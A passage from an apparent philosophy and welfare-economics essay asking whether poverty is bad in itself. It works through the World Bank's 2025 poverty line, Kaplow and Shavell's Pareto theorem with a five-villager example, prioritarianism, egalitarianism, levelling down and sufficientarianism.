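A planner also needs a poverty line. In June 2025 the World Bank raised its line for extreme poverty from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day, and its estimate of the number of extremely poor people in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (World Bank, 2025) explains that staff converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into a common currency that adjusts for price differences. They then rounded the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04, to the nearest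 ten cents.

Some of the increase came from using 2021 prices instead of 2017 prices. But Our World in Data (2025) points out that the line also rose in real terms. Low-income countries had improved their surveys, which now recorded more of what households consume, and had drawn up new national lines to match. New data also changed the count of people in poverty, separately from the change in the line. The estimate for South Asia fell by 45 million, largely because of a new survey in India, while the estimate for Sub-Saharan Africa rose by 111 million.

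The extra 125 million people therefore partly reflect better information about prices and household consumption, which are matters of fact. Using the median line of the poorest countries, and then rounding it, is a convention. The World Bank also publishes a line typical of upper-middle-income countries, now $8.30, and by that line about 3.8 billion people were poor in 2022. It acknowledges that its lines for middle-income countries may have risen partly because countries expect more as they grow richer.

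A poverty line set by convention can also produce absurd counts. Several British studies set the line at the level of a state benefit. Sen points out that, on this definition, raising the benefit increases the number of people counted as poor and cutting it reduces that number.

It would be odd to value being above a line of this kind for its own sake. Someone who did would have to conclude that 2022 had been worse than she thought whenever an institution adopted a higher line, even if she had learned nothing new about how anyone lived. But convention decides only where poverty begins, just as it decides the age at which a child becomes an adult. Children grow up wherever that age is set, and a person living on $2.50 a day was as hungry before the line rose in June 2025 as afterwards.

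### Describing and condemning

Calling someone poor seems to imply that they have a claim to help, as well as describing their income. This may explain why people argue fiercely about where to draw the line. The philosopher Brenda Shaw, whom Wolff and colleagues discuss, objects to including people who lack such things as a colour television or an annual holiday. She seems to worry that helping them to live comfortably would then appear as important as saving lives in the poorest countries. Richard Hull, another philosopher, replies that relative poverty is less urgent but still urgent. Shaw and Hull could agree completely about what people in Britain own and still disagree about what others should do for them.

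The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "thick" for concepts that both describe and evaluate, such as "brutal" and "treacherous". Someone who calls an act treacherous is reporting that it betrayed a trust and also condemning it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin, because they evaluate an act but barely describe it. Some philosophers think that a thick concept is just a description with an attitude attached, and that we could separate the two. Williams doubted this, because he thought that someone who didn't understand why people condemn treachery would not know which new cases to call treacherous.

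By his point, whether poverty is a thick concept depends on how we define it. A computer can find everyone with an income below $3.00 a day without any information about why low income matters, so the World Bank's concept of extreme poverty is descriptive, even though people made value judgements when they chose the line. A computer could not apply Sen's definition in the same way, because which capabilities are basic depends on what people have reason to value. Townsend's definition also contains a value judgement about what standard of living is reasonable, although he leaves that judgement to the society in question.

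The everyday use of "poverty" seems closer to Townsend's and Sen's than to the World Bank's. Wolff and colleagues call the word emotive, and Sen's example of the Cadillac buyer shows that people refuse to apply it to someone who has less than others but nothing to complain of. But the word isn't always negative. Christian writers have praised poverty, and a monk who takes a vow of poverty isn't calling it a misfortune. The everyday concept is probably thick in most uses, but loosely enough that people can also use it as a plain description.

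If poverty is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, then we should expect nearly everyone to agree that poverty is bad. But their agreement doesn't show that poverty is bad in itself, because people can use a thick concept to criticize something entirely for its effects. For example, "dangerous" both describes and evaluates, but a dangerous road is bad because of the accidents it might cause.

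### What makes a life go badly

Philosophers usually group theories of welfare into three kinds. On the first, a person's life goes well because she enjoys it; on the second, because she gets what she wants; and on the third, because it contains things that are good for her whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Whether poverty is part of low welfare depends on which kind of theory is right and on what poverty is.

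If only pleasure and pain matter, a low income makes a life worse by causing hunger, worry and other unpleasant experiences. The same is true of most capability deprivation. Being unable to read, for example, would reduce a person's welfare only by making her enjoy her life less. Shame is a partial exception, because feeling ashamed is itself unpleasant. If we defined poverty to include feeling ashamed, and not just being unable to avoid shame, that part of poverty would also be part of low welfare.

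Sen's main objection to the theory that only pleasure matters concerns a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has taught to be satisfied. He finds it impossible to believe that she is doing well just because she is happy. A defender of the theory can reply that illness and overwork will probably make her suffer in the end, or that she would be happier still without them. These replies may be true, but they depend on the facts of her case. If she is as happy as she could be, the theory implies that poverty has done her no harm.

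If welfare is getting what one wants, the answer varies from person to person. Suppose a villager wants to feed her children and visit her mother in the next town. A low income makes her life worse by preventing her from doing so. If she also wants not to be poor, for its own sake, her poverty leaves that desire unsatisfied and is itself part of what makes her life go badly. For a monk who wants to be poor, poverty is part of what makes his life go well.

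Relying on her desires raises two difficulties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people in severe hardship often stop wanting what they can't expect to get. Economists call desires that adjust in this way adaptive preferences. If the villager lost hope and stopped minding her poverty, this theory would imply that it was no longer part of a bad life, though nothing else about it had changed. Sen also argues that people normally want things because they value them, and not the other way round. If she wants to escape poverty because she finds it degrading, she already thinks it is bad, and her desire doesn't explain what is bad about it.

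Lists of things that are good for people regardless of what they want usually include health, knowledge and friendship. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's similar list of central capabilities includes being able to live a life of normal length, to have adequate food and shelter, and to live among others without humiliation. Income is not one of these items, so on a list like this a low income is a cause of low welfare. But a person who is poor in Sen's sense lacks some of the things on the list, so her poverty is part of her low welfare. Poverty in Townsend's sense is harder to place. If taking part in community life is on the list, being unable to do so is part of low welfare, but not having a Sunday joint is at most one reason a person might feel left out.

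Even this depends on how one interprets Nussbaum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her as listing the constituents of a flourishing life, but according to Wolff and colleagues she presents her capabilities as preconditions for any kind of good life. If they are only preconditions, lacking them is an obstacle to a good life, and poverty is a cause of low welfare rather than a part of it.

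| What makes a life go well | Poverty as low income | Poverty as relative deprivation | Poverty as capability deprivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | cause | cause | cause, apart from any felt shame |
| Getting what one wants | cause, or part if she wants not to be poor for its own sake | the same | the same |
| A list of goods | cause | part, if the list includes social participation | part, if the list includes the missing capabilities |

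On any of these theories, poverty can also be a sign of low welfare without causing it. Suppose the poorest villager earns only 40 because an incurable illness keeps her from working. Her low income is evidence that her life is going badly, but much of what is wrong is the illness, which more money would not cure. Income can be a misleading sign. Sen reports that African American men in the 1990s were many times richer than men in China or the Indian state of Kerala, but less likely to survive to old age.

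The claim that poverty is only ever a cause of low welfare, and never part of it, is nearly true if poverty means low income. The exception is a person who wants not to be poor for its own sake, on a theory that welfare is getting what one wants. If poverty means lacking certain capabilities, the claim holds on a theory that welfare is pleasure, but not on one that counts those capabilities as good for people in themselves.

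A planner who accepts that poverty is a constituent still has no reason to give it a separate term alongside welfare. Suppose each villager's welfare is wᵢ = hᵢ − b·dᵢ. Here dᵢ is the extent of her deprivation, b is how much each unit of it takes from her life directly, and hᵢ covers everything else, including any effects of the deprivation on her health or happiness. Adding up welfare gives:

Σ wᵢ = Σ hᵢ − b Σ dᵢ

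Total welfare already includes poverty. If the planner also subtracted c Σ dᵢ, she would count each unit of deprivation as a direct loss of b + c, even though it directly lowers the deprived person's welfare by only b. To justify the extra c, she would have to show that poverty is bad beyond the harm it does to poor people.

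## Why hold that only welfare counts?

Welfarists doubt that the planner could ever justify the extra c. It changes her choice only when the option with less poverty has no more total welfare than the alternative, and often it has less. She has already counted the hunger, the shame and anything else that poverty does to the poor, so a welfarist will ask for whose sake she wants to reduce poverty further.

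The case for counting only welfare is strongest when pursuing something else would make everybody worse off. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused people of "rule worship" if they stick to a rule even when breaking it would prevent suffering. A planner who made all five villagers worse off so that fewer of them fell below a poverty line would seem to deserve the same charge.

The Pareto principle forbids such choices. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), the law professor Howard Chang distinguishes two versions. On the strong version, a state is better if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, while on the weak version it is certain to be better only if everyone prefers it. Even Sen, who rejects the principle as a universal rule, grants that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer.

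Two Harvard scholars, Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, claim that anyone who accepts even the weak version has to be a welfarist. The weak version looks undemanding because it does not apply to a policy that helps four villagers and hurts the fifth, and nearly every real policy hurts somebody.

### Kaplow and Shavell's theorem

The proof, from Kaplow and Shavell's *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), concerns a function F that scores every state of the world. If F is not welfarist, it must give different scores to some pair of states even though each person is as well off in one as in the other, as in the earlier test with two villages.

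The theorem needs two assumptions. First, there is some good, such as clean water, of which more makes everyone better off. Second, F is continuous in that good, which means that a small enough change in the amount of water changes the score by as little as we like. The proof then takes five steps:

1. Suppose F is not welfarist. Then there are two states, A and B, in which each person is equally well off, but F(B) is higher than F(A).
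2. Start from A and give everyone a little more water. Call the result A⁺. Everyone is better off in A⁺ than in A.
3. Each person is as well off in A as in B, so everyone is also better off in A⁺ than in B.
4. Because F is continuous in water, we can make the extra amount so small that F(A⁺) is still lower than F(B).
5. F therefore ranks B above A⁺, although everyone is better off in A⁺. This violates the weak Pareto principle.

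The proof works whatever F depends on besides welfare. Kaplow and Shavell had in mind principles such as making the punishment fit the crime, and they also apply the theorem to the view that policy should aim at people's capabilities instead of their utilities. The theorem does not apply to someone who thinks capabilities are part of welfare, since her function can still depend on welfare alone.

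### A planner who subtracts five

Suppose the planner scores each state by total welfare minus 5 for each poor person. To apply the theorem, we have to let welfare depend on leisure and clean water as well as income.

Four villagers have the same lives in states A and B, with incomes of 40, 60, 150 and 300. The fifth earns 95 in A and has her evenings free. In B she earns 105 but works late, and the extra money exactly makes up for the lost leisure. Total welfare is 23 in both states. Then a new well in A raises each villager's welfare by 0.5 and leaves all incomes unchanged.

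| | Poor villagers | Total welfare | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 23 | 23 − 15 = 8 |
| B | 2 | 23 | 23 − 10 = 13 |
| A with the well | 3 | 25.5 | 25.5 − 15 = 10.5 |

The planner still prefers B, though all five villagers are better off in A with the well. The gain she turns down is large, since on the logarithmic scale a villager would need 65% more income to gain 0.5.

Her score jumps by 5 whenever someone's income crosses 100, so it is not continuous in income. The theorem still applies, because it requires continuity in only one good. Her score is continuous in water, which affects it only through welfare.

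She could choose a smaller penalty. With a penalty of c for each poor person, she prefers B whenever the well is worth less than c/5 to each villager. If c is 0.1, she turns down only gains below 0.02 per villager, but in those cases she still makes everyone worse off to keep the number of poor people down. Penalizing the total shortfall instead would not help, since A has a shortfall of 5 that B lacks. Matthew Adler, in *Well-Being and Equity*, warns that poverty metrics in general may conflict with the Pareto principle.

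If poverty in itself makes a life worse, the fifth villager's free evenings in A have to make up for being poor as well as for the missing 10 units of income. If they do, a planner who cares only about welfare has no reason to prefer B.

Kaplow and Shavell also argue from what they call the symmetric case, in which everyone is in the same position. Suppose all five villagers can earn 95 with free evenings or 105 with late nights, and each has a welfare of 4.6 with free evenings but only 4.4 with late nights. The planner scores the village with free evenings at 23 − 25 = −2 and the one with late nights at 22, so she would have everyone work late, even though this makes all five worse off.

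In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, Chang (2000) questions the relevance of this case because real people are not in identical positions. He is right that the planner may never have to choose between two such villages. People's interests differ, so a seriously proposed policy is rarely worse for everyone than another available one. But if she thinks late nights would be the wrong choice for the identical villagers, she already disagrees with her own function.

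### One society or many

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment published under the same title, object that the theorem does not cover every non-welfarist view. Their objection depends on the concept of a profile, which in social choice theory is a record of how well off each person would be in every possible state. Villagers who love leisure, for example, have a different profile from villagers who find it dull. Most definitions of welfarism in the field, including Blackorby and colleagues', require the same ordering of lists of welfare levels for every profile, but Kaplow and Shavell's proof deals with one profile at a time.

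Suppose a planner advises two villages. In one, where the grandparents were serfs, she judges policies by the welfare of the worst-off villager. In the other, she judges them by the sum of everyone's welfare. Within each village she considers only welfare, and if everyone gains, she ranks the change as an improvement, so she never violates the Pareto principle. But a fact about history determines which rule she uses, and by the usual definition that makes her a non-welfarist. Ruling out a view like hers requires further assumptions that link the rankings of different societies.

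Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but replied that it did not matter, because their argument was aimed at people who want decisions within a single society to depend on something besides welfare. For example, someone who insists that punishment fit the crime will distinguish between two legal systems in the same country even if each citizen is equally well off under both. They added that they find the further assumptions compelling anyway.

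The title of the 2001 article is therefore too strong on the standard definition. But the reply succeeds for poverty, because anyone who thinks that poverty is bad apart from its effects on welfare will prefer B to A within one village, and the theorem applies directly to her.

### Keeping both poverty and the Pareto principle

The planner could give weight to poverty and still never oppose a change that benefits everyone, but the ways to do this are hard to combine with a utility function.

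One way to let poverty count while still treating equally well-off states as equally good is to give up transitivity. According to *A choice-functional characterization of welfarism* (Nebel 2024), treating such states as equally good leads to welfarism only if social preferences are transitive, even within a single profile. A planner might be indifferent between the village with free food and the equally well-off village where nobody is poor. She might also be indifferent between the free-food village and a third village, yet prefer the village without poverty to the third. Poverty would then affect her rankings, although she never prefers one of two equally well-off villages to the other. But no utility function can represent these preferences, because her two indifferences would require all three villages to have the same score, and she prefers one of them to another.

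She could also use poverty as a tiebreaker, which Chang offers as an example of a theory that gives up continuity. The planner compares total welfare first and counts the poor only if the totals are equal. Both totals are 23, so she prefers B to A, but she switches to A as soon as the well adds anything. If everyone gains, the total rises, so she always respects the Pareto principle.

No utility function can represent this planner's preferences either, assuming that total welfare can take any value in some range. At each level of welfare, a village without poverty needs a higher score than a village with it, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels of welfare can't overlap, because the planner always prefers more welfare. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of welfare. There are infinitely many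 of both, but Georg Cantor proved that a range contains more points than there are fractions.

Poverty as a tiebreaker would also matter very little in practice, because two policies hardly ever produce exactly the same total welfare.

### Two men and a novel

If the planner keeps her utility function and her penalty for poverty, she will have to reject the Pareto principle in some cases. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) gives a reason to reject it that doesn't involve poverty. Sen's example has two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The first man, a prude, would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The second man, who is lewd, would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

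Suppose a prude and a lewd man each have the right to decide whether to read a book. The prude doesn't want to read it, so it is better for nobody to read it than for him to. The lewd man does want to, so it is better for him to read it than for nobody to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so by the Pareto principle that is better too. As Econlib's *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice* explains, social preferences are then circular, with every option worse than some other. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule.

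Chang thinks that we can keep both the right and the principle if people may waive their rights. The prude is entitled not to read the book, but he would gladly read it if that were the only way to keep it from the lewd man. A similar rule would work for the planner. She would treat the state with the highest score as the one the villagers are entitled to, and let them leave it for any state that they all prefer. If the only options were A with the well and B, she would begin with B, and the villagers would all choose A with the well. Her concern about poverty would decide only cases where the villagers' interests conflict.

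A planner who takes waivable rights seriously may find that her ranking of two options depends on a third. In Sen's example, she ranks the prude reading the book above nobody reading it if the lewd man could otherwise get hold of it, and below if he could not. Kaplow and Shavell call this kind of dependence absurd. Chang replies that taking waivable rights seriously involves it. That seems reasonable for two men bargaining over a book, but a planner who follows Chang's rule can't express her ranking in a utility function, which gives each outcome the same number whatever else is available.

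How much Sen's example helps her depends on what "utility" means. Both men prefer that the prude read the book, but their preferences are largely about what the other man reads, and satisfying them may not make either man better off. The example therefore counts mostly against the rule that we should always follow unanimous preferences, and much less against the rule that we should not make everyone worse off, which the planner breaks when she prefers B to A with the well. Many economists can't make much use of this distinction, since they measure people's welfare by their preferences.

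Sen later objected to welfarism itself. As Chang recounts, Sen in 1979 compared two ways a poor man might gain at a richer man's expense. In one, the government taxes the richer man and gives the poor man the money. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the richer man, and the poor man enjoys this exactly as much as he would have enjoyed the money. Each man is as well off in the second case as in the first. A welfarist has to call the two outcomes equally good, because she can't take into account where anyone's welfare came from.

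One welfarist answer comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who called similar cases about the persecution of minorities "fantastic" and thought that real persecutors never enjoy themselves enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang points out that we need only imagine more persecutors and fewer victims. A better answer may be that sadistic pleasure does not make a life go better, so the torturer is not as well off as the man who received the money. This answer fits a theory of welfare as a list of goods better than a theory on which all pleasure counts.

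Even if Sen's example refutes welfarism, it doesn't follow that poverty should count beyond its effect on welfare. Readers react to the torture in one of the example's outcomes, but nobody wrongs anybody in the village with free food. Someone could agree with Sen that the source of people's welfare matters and still see nothing to regret in three low incomes that do no harm.

The theorem doesn't refute the planner either. Kaplow and Shavell have proved that she can't combine a continuous score, a weight on poverty beyond welfare and the Pareto principle, but not that she should keep the Pareto principle. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, argues that their Pareto argument provides no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics, and this seems right. A planner who thinks B better than A already believes that a state can be better without being better for anyone. It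 would be strange for her to deny that the difference is worth some small sacrifice from each villager, which is all the theorem commits her to.

The theorem may still change minds. Many people believe both that poverty is bad in itself and that nobody should make everyone worse off, and have never noticed a tension between the two. Many of them will be more certain of the second belief. But the theorem does not establish what welfare consists of or how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

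### Favouring the poor without a term for poverty

The weighing matters because it can lead a welfarist to favor the poor, even though welfarism can sound indifferent to them. As we saw earlier, if welfare is the logarithm of income, a planner who adds up welfare would rather give 10 units to the villager with 40 than to the villager with 90. The table compares that result with two other ways of scoring the same gift.

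| Effect of 10 more units | Villager with 40 | Villager with 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in total welfare | ln(50/40) = 0.223 | ln(100/90) = 0.105 |
| Fall in the number of poor | 0 | 1 |
| Gain in total welfare minus 5 per poor person | 0.223 | 5.105 |
| Gain in the sum of √welfare | 0.057 | 0.025 |

The planner who adds up welfare favours the poorest villager without any separate concern for poverty, because income does more for the poor. Kaplow and Shavell count this idea as welfarist, since it is "based only on individuals' well-being". The planner who subtracts 5 for each poor person instead gives the money to the villager with 90, who needs exactly 10 more to reach the poverty line. In this case, including poverty in the function leaves the poorest villager worse off.

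However, diminishing returns to income do not always favour the poor. If the poorest villager has an illness that money can't relieve and no other use for money, another 10 units may add almost nothing to her welfare. A planner who adds up welfare would give the money to someone else, even someone rich.

Some welfarists go further and count a gain in welfare for more if the person who receives it is worse off. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. Adler, who defends it, adds up transformed welfare levels:

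Σ g(wᵢ)

The function g is strictly increasing, so more welfare for anyone always raises the total. It is also strictly concave, like the logarithm or the square root. If the poorest villager and the richest each gain 0.1 units of welfare, a planner who adds up welfare counts the two gains equally. With the square root, the poorest villager's gain counts for about 24% more. This effect is separate from the diminishing value of income, and the last row of the table combines the two. In that row, the gain to the poorest villager is 2.3 times the other, compared with 2.1 times in the first row.

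The theorem does not apply to prioritarians, who give A and B the same score because each villager has the same welfare in both, and who always approve of the well. Adler holds that concern for the worse-off is a better reason to depart from simply adding up welfare than the belief that equality is valuable in itself. Prioritarians also use no poverty line, so a villager's claim on the planner does not suddenly drop when her income reaches 100.

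But prioritarians face a version of the same problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose every villager has a welfare of 4, and a new crop has an even chance of raising everyone to 5.1 or lowering everyone to 3. The crop raises each person's expected welfare to 4.05, but it lowers the expected prioritarian score per person from √4 = 2 to about 1.995, the average of √5.1 and √3. A planner who maximises the expected score would therefore refuse the crop, although it improves every villager's prospects. Adler accepts this result. He thinks the Pareto principle should apply to how people's lives actually turn out, but not to their prospects. A welfarist who adds up welfare avoids the problem, and may ask why what is better for everyone should be decisive only once the outcome is known.

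### Four uses for non-welfare principles

Kaplow and Shavell do not want people to stop talking about fairness, desert or poverty. They leave four roles for principles that do not mention welfare:

- as tastes, which people may want to see satisfied;
- as proxies for welfare;
- as rules to bind agents whom nobody can trust to pursue welfare;
- as moral teaching for everyday life.

A taste counts because satisfying it can make someone better off. If the richest villager hates to see poverty around her, her distress lowers total welfare. A welfarist will count that distress along with the effects on the poor, and will weight it by how much she minds.

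A planner who uses the shortfall as a rough guide to welfare is treating poverty as a proxy. Similarly, a ministry might do more for welfare by targeting low incomes than by trying to measure welfare itself.

A rule for officials has a different purpose, which is to limit their discretion. Suppose a minister is told to spend money wherever it will do the most for welfare. He could give it to his cousins and claim that they were unusually unhappy, and it would be hard to prove him wrong. If the rule is to spend it on people with incomes below 100, an auditor can check whether he followed it. This rule will sometimes require the wrong choice. For example, he might have to choose B even when he can see that everyone would be better off in A with the well. A welfarist can accept such mistakes if discretion would lead to worse ones.

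Moral teaching works in a similar way, except that people apply the rule to themselves. A child who learns to help the poor without calculating will probably do more good than one who learns to estimate marginal welfare. Taggart connects this to Hare's distinction between intuitive moral thinking, which is quick and often emotional, and critical thinking, which compares the consequences of every option. Kaplow and Shavell address their argument to academics and policy analysts, and say it does not make ordinary social norms inappropriate in everyday life.

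This last role also lets welfarists explain why poverty seems bad in itself. People who learned as children to respond to poverty directly, and who have nearly always seen it together with suffering, might well still object to it in an imaginary village where it does no harm. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken, since most people also learned as children that it is wrong to make everyone worse off.

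## Why hold that poverty or inequality is bad in itself?

In the village with free food, three people have low incomes, but their lives go no worse for it. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, asks why an ideal should matter to us if it makes no difference to anyone's life. Someone who thinks that poverty or inequality is bad in itself needs to show that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, and that poverty or inequality can make it so. There are good arguments for the first claim, but the arguments for the second mostly support a concern with something other than poverty, such as fairness or equal standing.

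### Worse, but for nobody

Many objections to egalitarianism assume that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for no one. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin calls this assumption "the Slogan" and offers two counterexamples.

One example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A generation can have children at once and use up its natural resources, or it can conserve them and have children a few years later. If it uses them up, the parents live better, but their children live worse than the later children would have. But the later children would be different people, because they would grow from different eggs and sperm. Nobody is worse off under the wasteful policy, because the children who suffer the shortages would not otherwise have existed. Most people still think the wasteful policy is worse.

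Temkin's own example is about saints and sinners in the afterlife. At first the saints live well and the sinners live badly. Then the sinners come to live better than the saints, whose lives stay just as good as before. Temkin thinks this change is bad for nobody but still makes things worse, because the sinners don't deserve it. Broome agrees that the change may be bad, but only because the saints suffer an injustice, which is bad for them. Temkin replies that the saints might live in a separate heaven and never hear about the sinners, or might hear about them and be glad. He also imagines an afterlife with no saints, in which sinners live better than even saints would deserve to. Anyone who finds that unjust can hardly claim that it is bad for the sinners.

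The Slogan looks false, but neither example has much to do with the village. A welfarist can prefer the policy of conserving resources simply because it leads to better lives. The afterlife example depends on desert, and nobody in the village deserves to be poor or rich. *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp 2003) proposes a narrower principle, the Welfarist Restriction, which neither example refutes. It applies when a choice doesn't affect who will exist, and it sets desert aside. Under this principle, a feature of an outcome that makes someone worse off can't count in the outcome's favour unless it also makes someone better off.

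### Unfairness between people

To reject Crisp's principle, egalitarians need a reason to think that inequality is bad in itself. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, imagines a world in which two halves of humanity don't know about each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. One half has a welfare of 100 and the other has 200. If everyone had 145, average welfare would be lower, but many people would think the world better. Their reason can't be envy, conflict or servility between the two halves, since neither knows the other exists. Parfit calls people telic egalitarians if they think it bad in itself that some people are worse off than others.

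In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), Temkin holds that inequality is bad because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, for example because they were born with a severe disability or into poverty. He therefore objects to how well some people's lives go relative to others', not to low income itself.

This makes his view less useful to an opponent of poverty than it first seems. In the two equally well-off villages, each villager has the same welfare, so the gaps in welfare are the same too. The fact that one village has three poor people gives Temkin no reason to prefer the other. A planner could adopt something close to his view by scoring each village by its total welfare minus a penalty for the gaps. She would think inequality bad in itself, but she would still be a welfarist by the exact definition, because her score would depend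 only on how well off each person was. (Temkin would also want to know who was at fault for being worse off, but that is not a fact about poverty either.)

Prioritarians such as Adler can also think it better for everyone to have 145, without valuing equality. Parfit compares the worse-off to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Whether prioritarians favour 145 for everyone depends on how much extra weight they give to the worse-off. If we score each person by the logarithm of her welfare, the average is 4.98 with equality and 4.95 without it. If we use the square root instead, the average is 12.04 with equality and 12.07 without it, so a planner who used the square root would choose inequality.

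We can test whether a person's concern is about inequality by asking whether helping the poorest villager would be just as urgent if her four better-off neighbours moved away and her life stayed the same. If the person says yes, their concern is with how badly off she is, not with others having more. Parfit suspects many people who call themselves egalitarians would say yes.

Crisp also suspects that our sense of relative fairness grew out of envy, which we then extended through sympathy to cases where other people have less. Temkin finds this implausible because egalitarians often feel guilty about their own good fortune, which they can't envy, and because we don't usually sympathise with feelings we think unreasonable. Crisp acknowledges that a principle could have grown out of envy and still be right.

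Other egalitarians, whom Parfit calls deontic egalitarians, think inequality is unjust but don't think it makes an outcome worse. On their view, injustice requires wrongdoing, so three villagers are treated unjustly if thieves make them poor but not if a bad harvest does. A planner who gave the village a lower score only if thieves had made people poor would be penalising theft rather than poverty.

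### Levelling down

Suppose half the people in a country are blind, and a disease then blinds everyone else. Nobody is better off, but there is less inequality. Telic egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, have to say that the disease made things better in one way. According to what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection, nothing about the change is good. Egalitarians can't answer this objection just by saying that they would never blind anyone, or that the loss of sight matters more than the gain in equality.

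Temkin accepts that the change is good in one way, because it removes an unfairness. He would not blind anybody, since "Equality is not all that matters." Parfit distinguishes two egalitarian positions on such cases. Strong egalitarians think that an increase in inequality can make an outcome worse overall even if it harms nobody. Moderate egalitarians think that if nobody is harmed, the benefits always outweigh the inequality. Moderates can still give inequality a lot of weight. Starting with everyone at 100, they would approve of raising half the people to 200. But they might oppose raising half to 200 while lowering the others to 70, although the average would rise to 135.

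A planner who thinks relative poverty is bad in itself faces the same objection. Suppose she sets the poverty line at 60% of the village's median income. The median is 90, so the line is 54 and one villager is poor. Then the villager with an income of 90 loses 25.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 40, 60, 90, 150, 300 | 40, 60, 65, 150, 300 |
| Median income | 90 | 65 |
| Poverty line | 54 | 39 |
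| Poor villagers | 1 | 0 |
| Total welfare | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| Sum of income gaps | 1,220 | 1,220 |

Nobody is poor any more, but one villager is worse off and nobody is better off. Inequality has not fallen either. The income gaps add up to the same total as before, and they are now a larger share of the village's income, which has shrunk. An egalitarian could therefore think the change was bad in every way, while a planner who thinks relative poverty is bad in itself would have to think it was good in one way.

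Being a moderate is also harder for her. Moderates rely on the fact that a large increase in inequality that harms nobody must come with large benefits, but the headcount can change a lot when incomes change very little. If the middle villager has 67, the line is 40.2 and the poorest villager is poor. If the middle villager then loses 1, the line drops to 39.6 and poverty disappears, while total welfare falls by only 0.015. However small the penalty for each poor person, there is some loss that benefits nobody but that the planner would count as an improvement overall.

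She could avoid this by penalising the shortfall from the line instead, as long as the penalty is small. When the middle villager's income drops from 90 to 65, the shortfall falls from 14 to 0. At a penalty of 0.01 per unit, she counts this as a gain of 0.14, which is less than the 0.33 of welfare the villager loses. She would still think the loss was good in one way, but not overall.

The poorest villager might feel less ashamed of her clothes if her neighbour could no longer afford expensive ones. But she would then be better off, so the example would no longer be one of levelling down. The planner's real concern would also be shame, with relative income only a rough measure of it.

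A fixed poverty line avoids this problem. If the same five people live in the village and the line stays at 100, poverty can fall only if a poor person's income rises, so taking money from someone can reduce it only if a poor person gets some of that money. A fixed line still conflicts with the Pareto principle.

Temkin thinks the Levelling Down Objection gets much of its force from the Slogan, and that egalitarians can resist the objection once they see that the Slogan is false. Parfit thinks the objection is more plausible than the general claim that nothing can be bad if it is bad for no one, so people can reject that claim and still be convinced by the example of blindness. He seems to be right, since it is easier to be sure that nothing good comes of blinding everybody than to be sure of a theory about what makes outcomes better. But he also thinks the objection is not decisive.

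### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt holds that economic inequality isn't objectionable in itself, and that what matters is that people have enough (Rondel 2016, *Egalitarians, sufficientarians, and mathematicians*). This view, called sufficientarianism, seems closer than egalitarianism to an objection to poverty, because "enough" is a threshold, like a poverty line. Deveaux (2017) questions whether economic inequality is as innocent as Frankfurt claims, citing evidence that it endangers growth and social mobility. But Frankfurt could accept this evidence, since it concerns the effects of inequality.

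Crisp defends a version of sufficientarianism with an example set in Beverly Hills. We can give fine wine to 10 rich people, raising each one's welfare from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising each one's from 90 to 92. Crisp thinks we have no reason to favour the rich just because they are worse off than the super-rich. He concludes that we should give priority to people out of compassion, and only until their lives are good enough. On his view, any non-trivial benefit to someone below that threshold takes absolute priority over benefits to people above it, and matters more the worse off the recipient is.

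Temkin suspects the example misleads us because we think of money. An actor who makes $1 million a film probably lives as well as one who makes $20 million, so there would be no reason to favour the first. Crisp replies that he meant the numbers to represent welfare and did not intend the example to describe our world. It is hard to read the example that way, though. If we imagine that the rich do have worse lives, perhaps because they are lonelier, it no longer seems obvious that we should be indifferent.

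Crisp's threshold also gives very different weight to people whose lives are almost the same. A modest benefit to one person just below the threshold would take priority over large benefits to thousands of people just above it. Crisp rejects absolute priority for the worst-off person on similar grounds, because it could require us to give her a chocolate instead of relieving the serious pain of 1,000 others. *Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weaker form of sufficientarianism, in which the extra weight shrinks gradually to zero as a person approaches the threshold. This removes the sudden change but makes the threshold much less important.

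Crisp's threshold is a level of welfare. The three poor villagers with free food may well be above it. If they are below it, they would be just as far below it in the village where nobody is poor, because their welfare is the same in both villages. So Crisp, too, has no reason to prefer the village without poverty. We could set the threshold as an amount of money instead, but then we would have to say what the money should be enough for. If the answer is a good life, having the money is valuable as a means.

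In *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, Cholewa proposes two thresholds, one fixed and one based on relative fairness, similar to having both an absolute and a relative poverty line. The relative threshold could bring back the Levelling Down Objection if it falls when other people become worse off.

### Standing as equals

In 1999 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarians had become too concerned with compensating people for bad luck. She thought they should aim to end oppression and create a community where people relate to each other as equals. Philosophers call views like hers relational egalitarianism.

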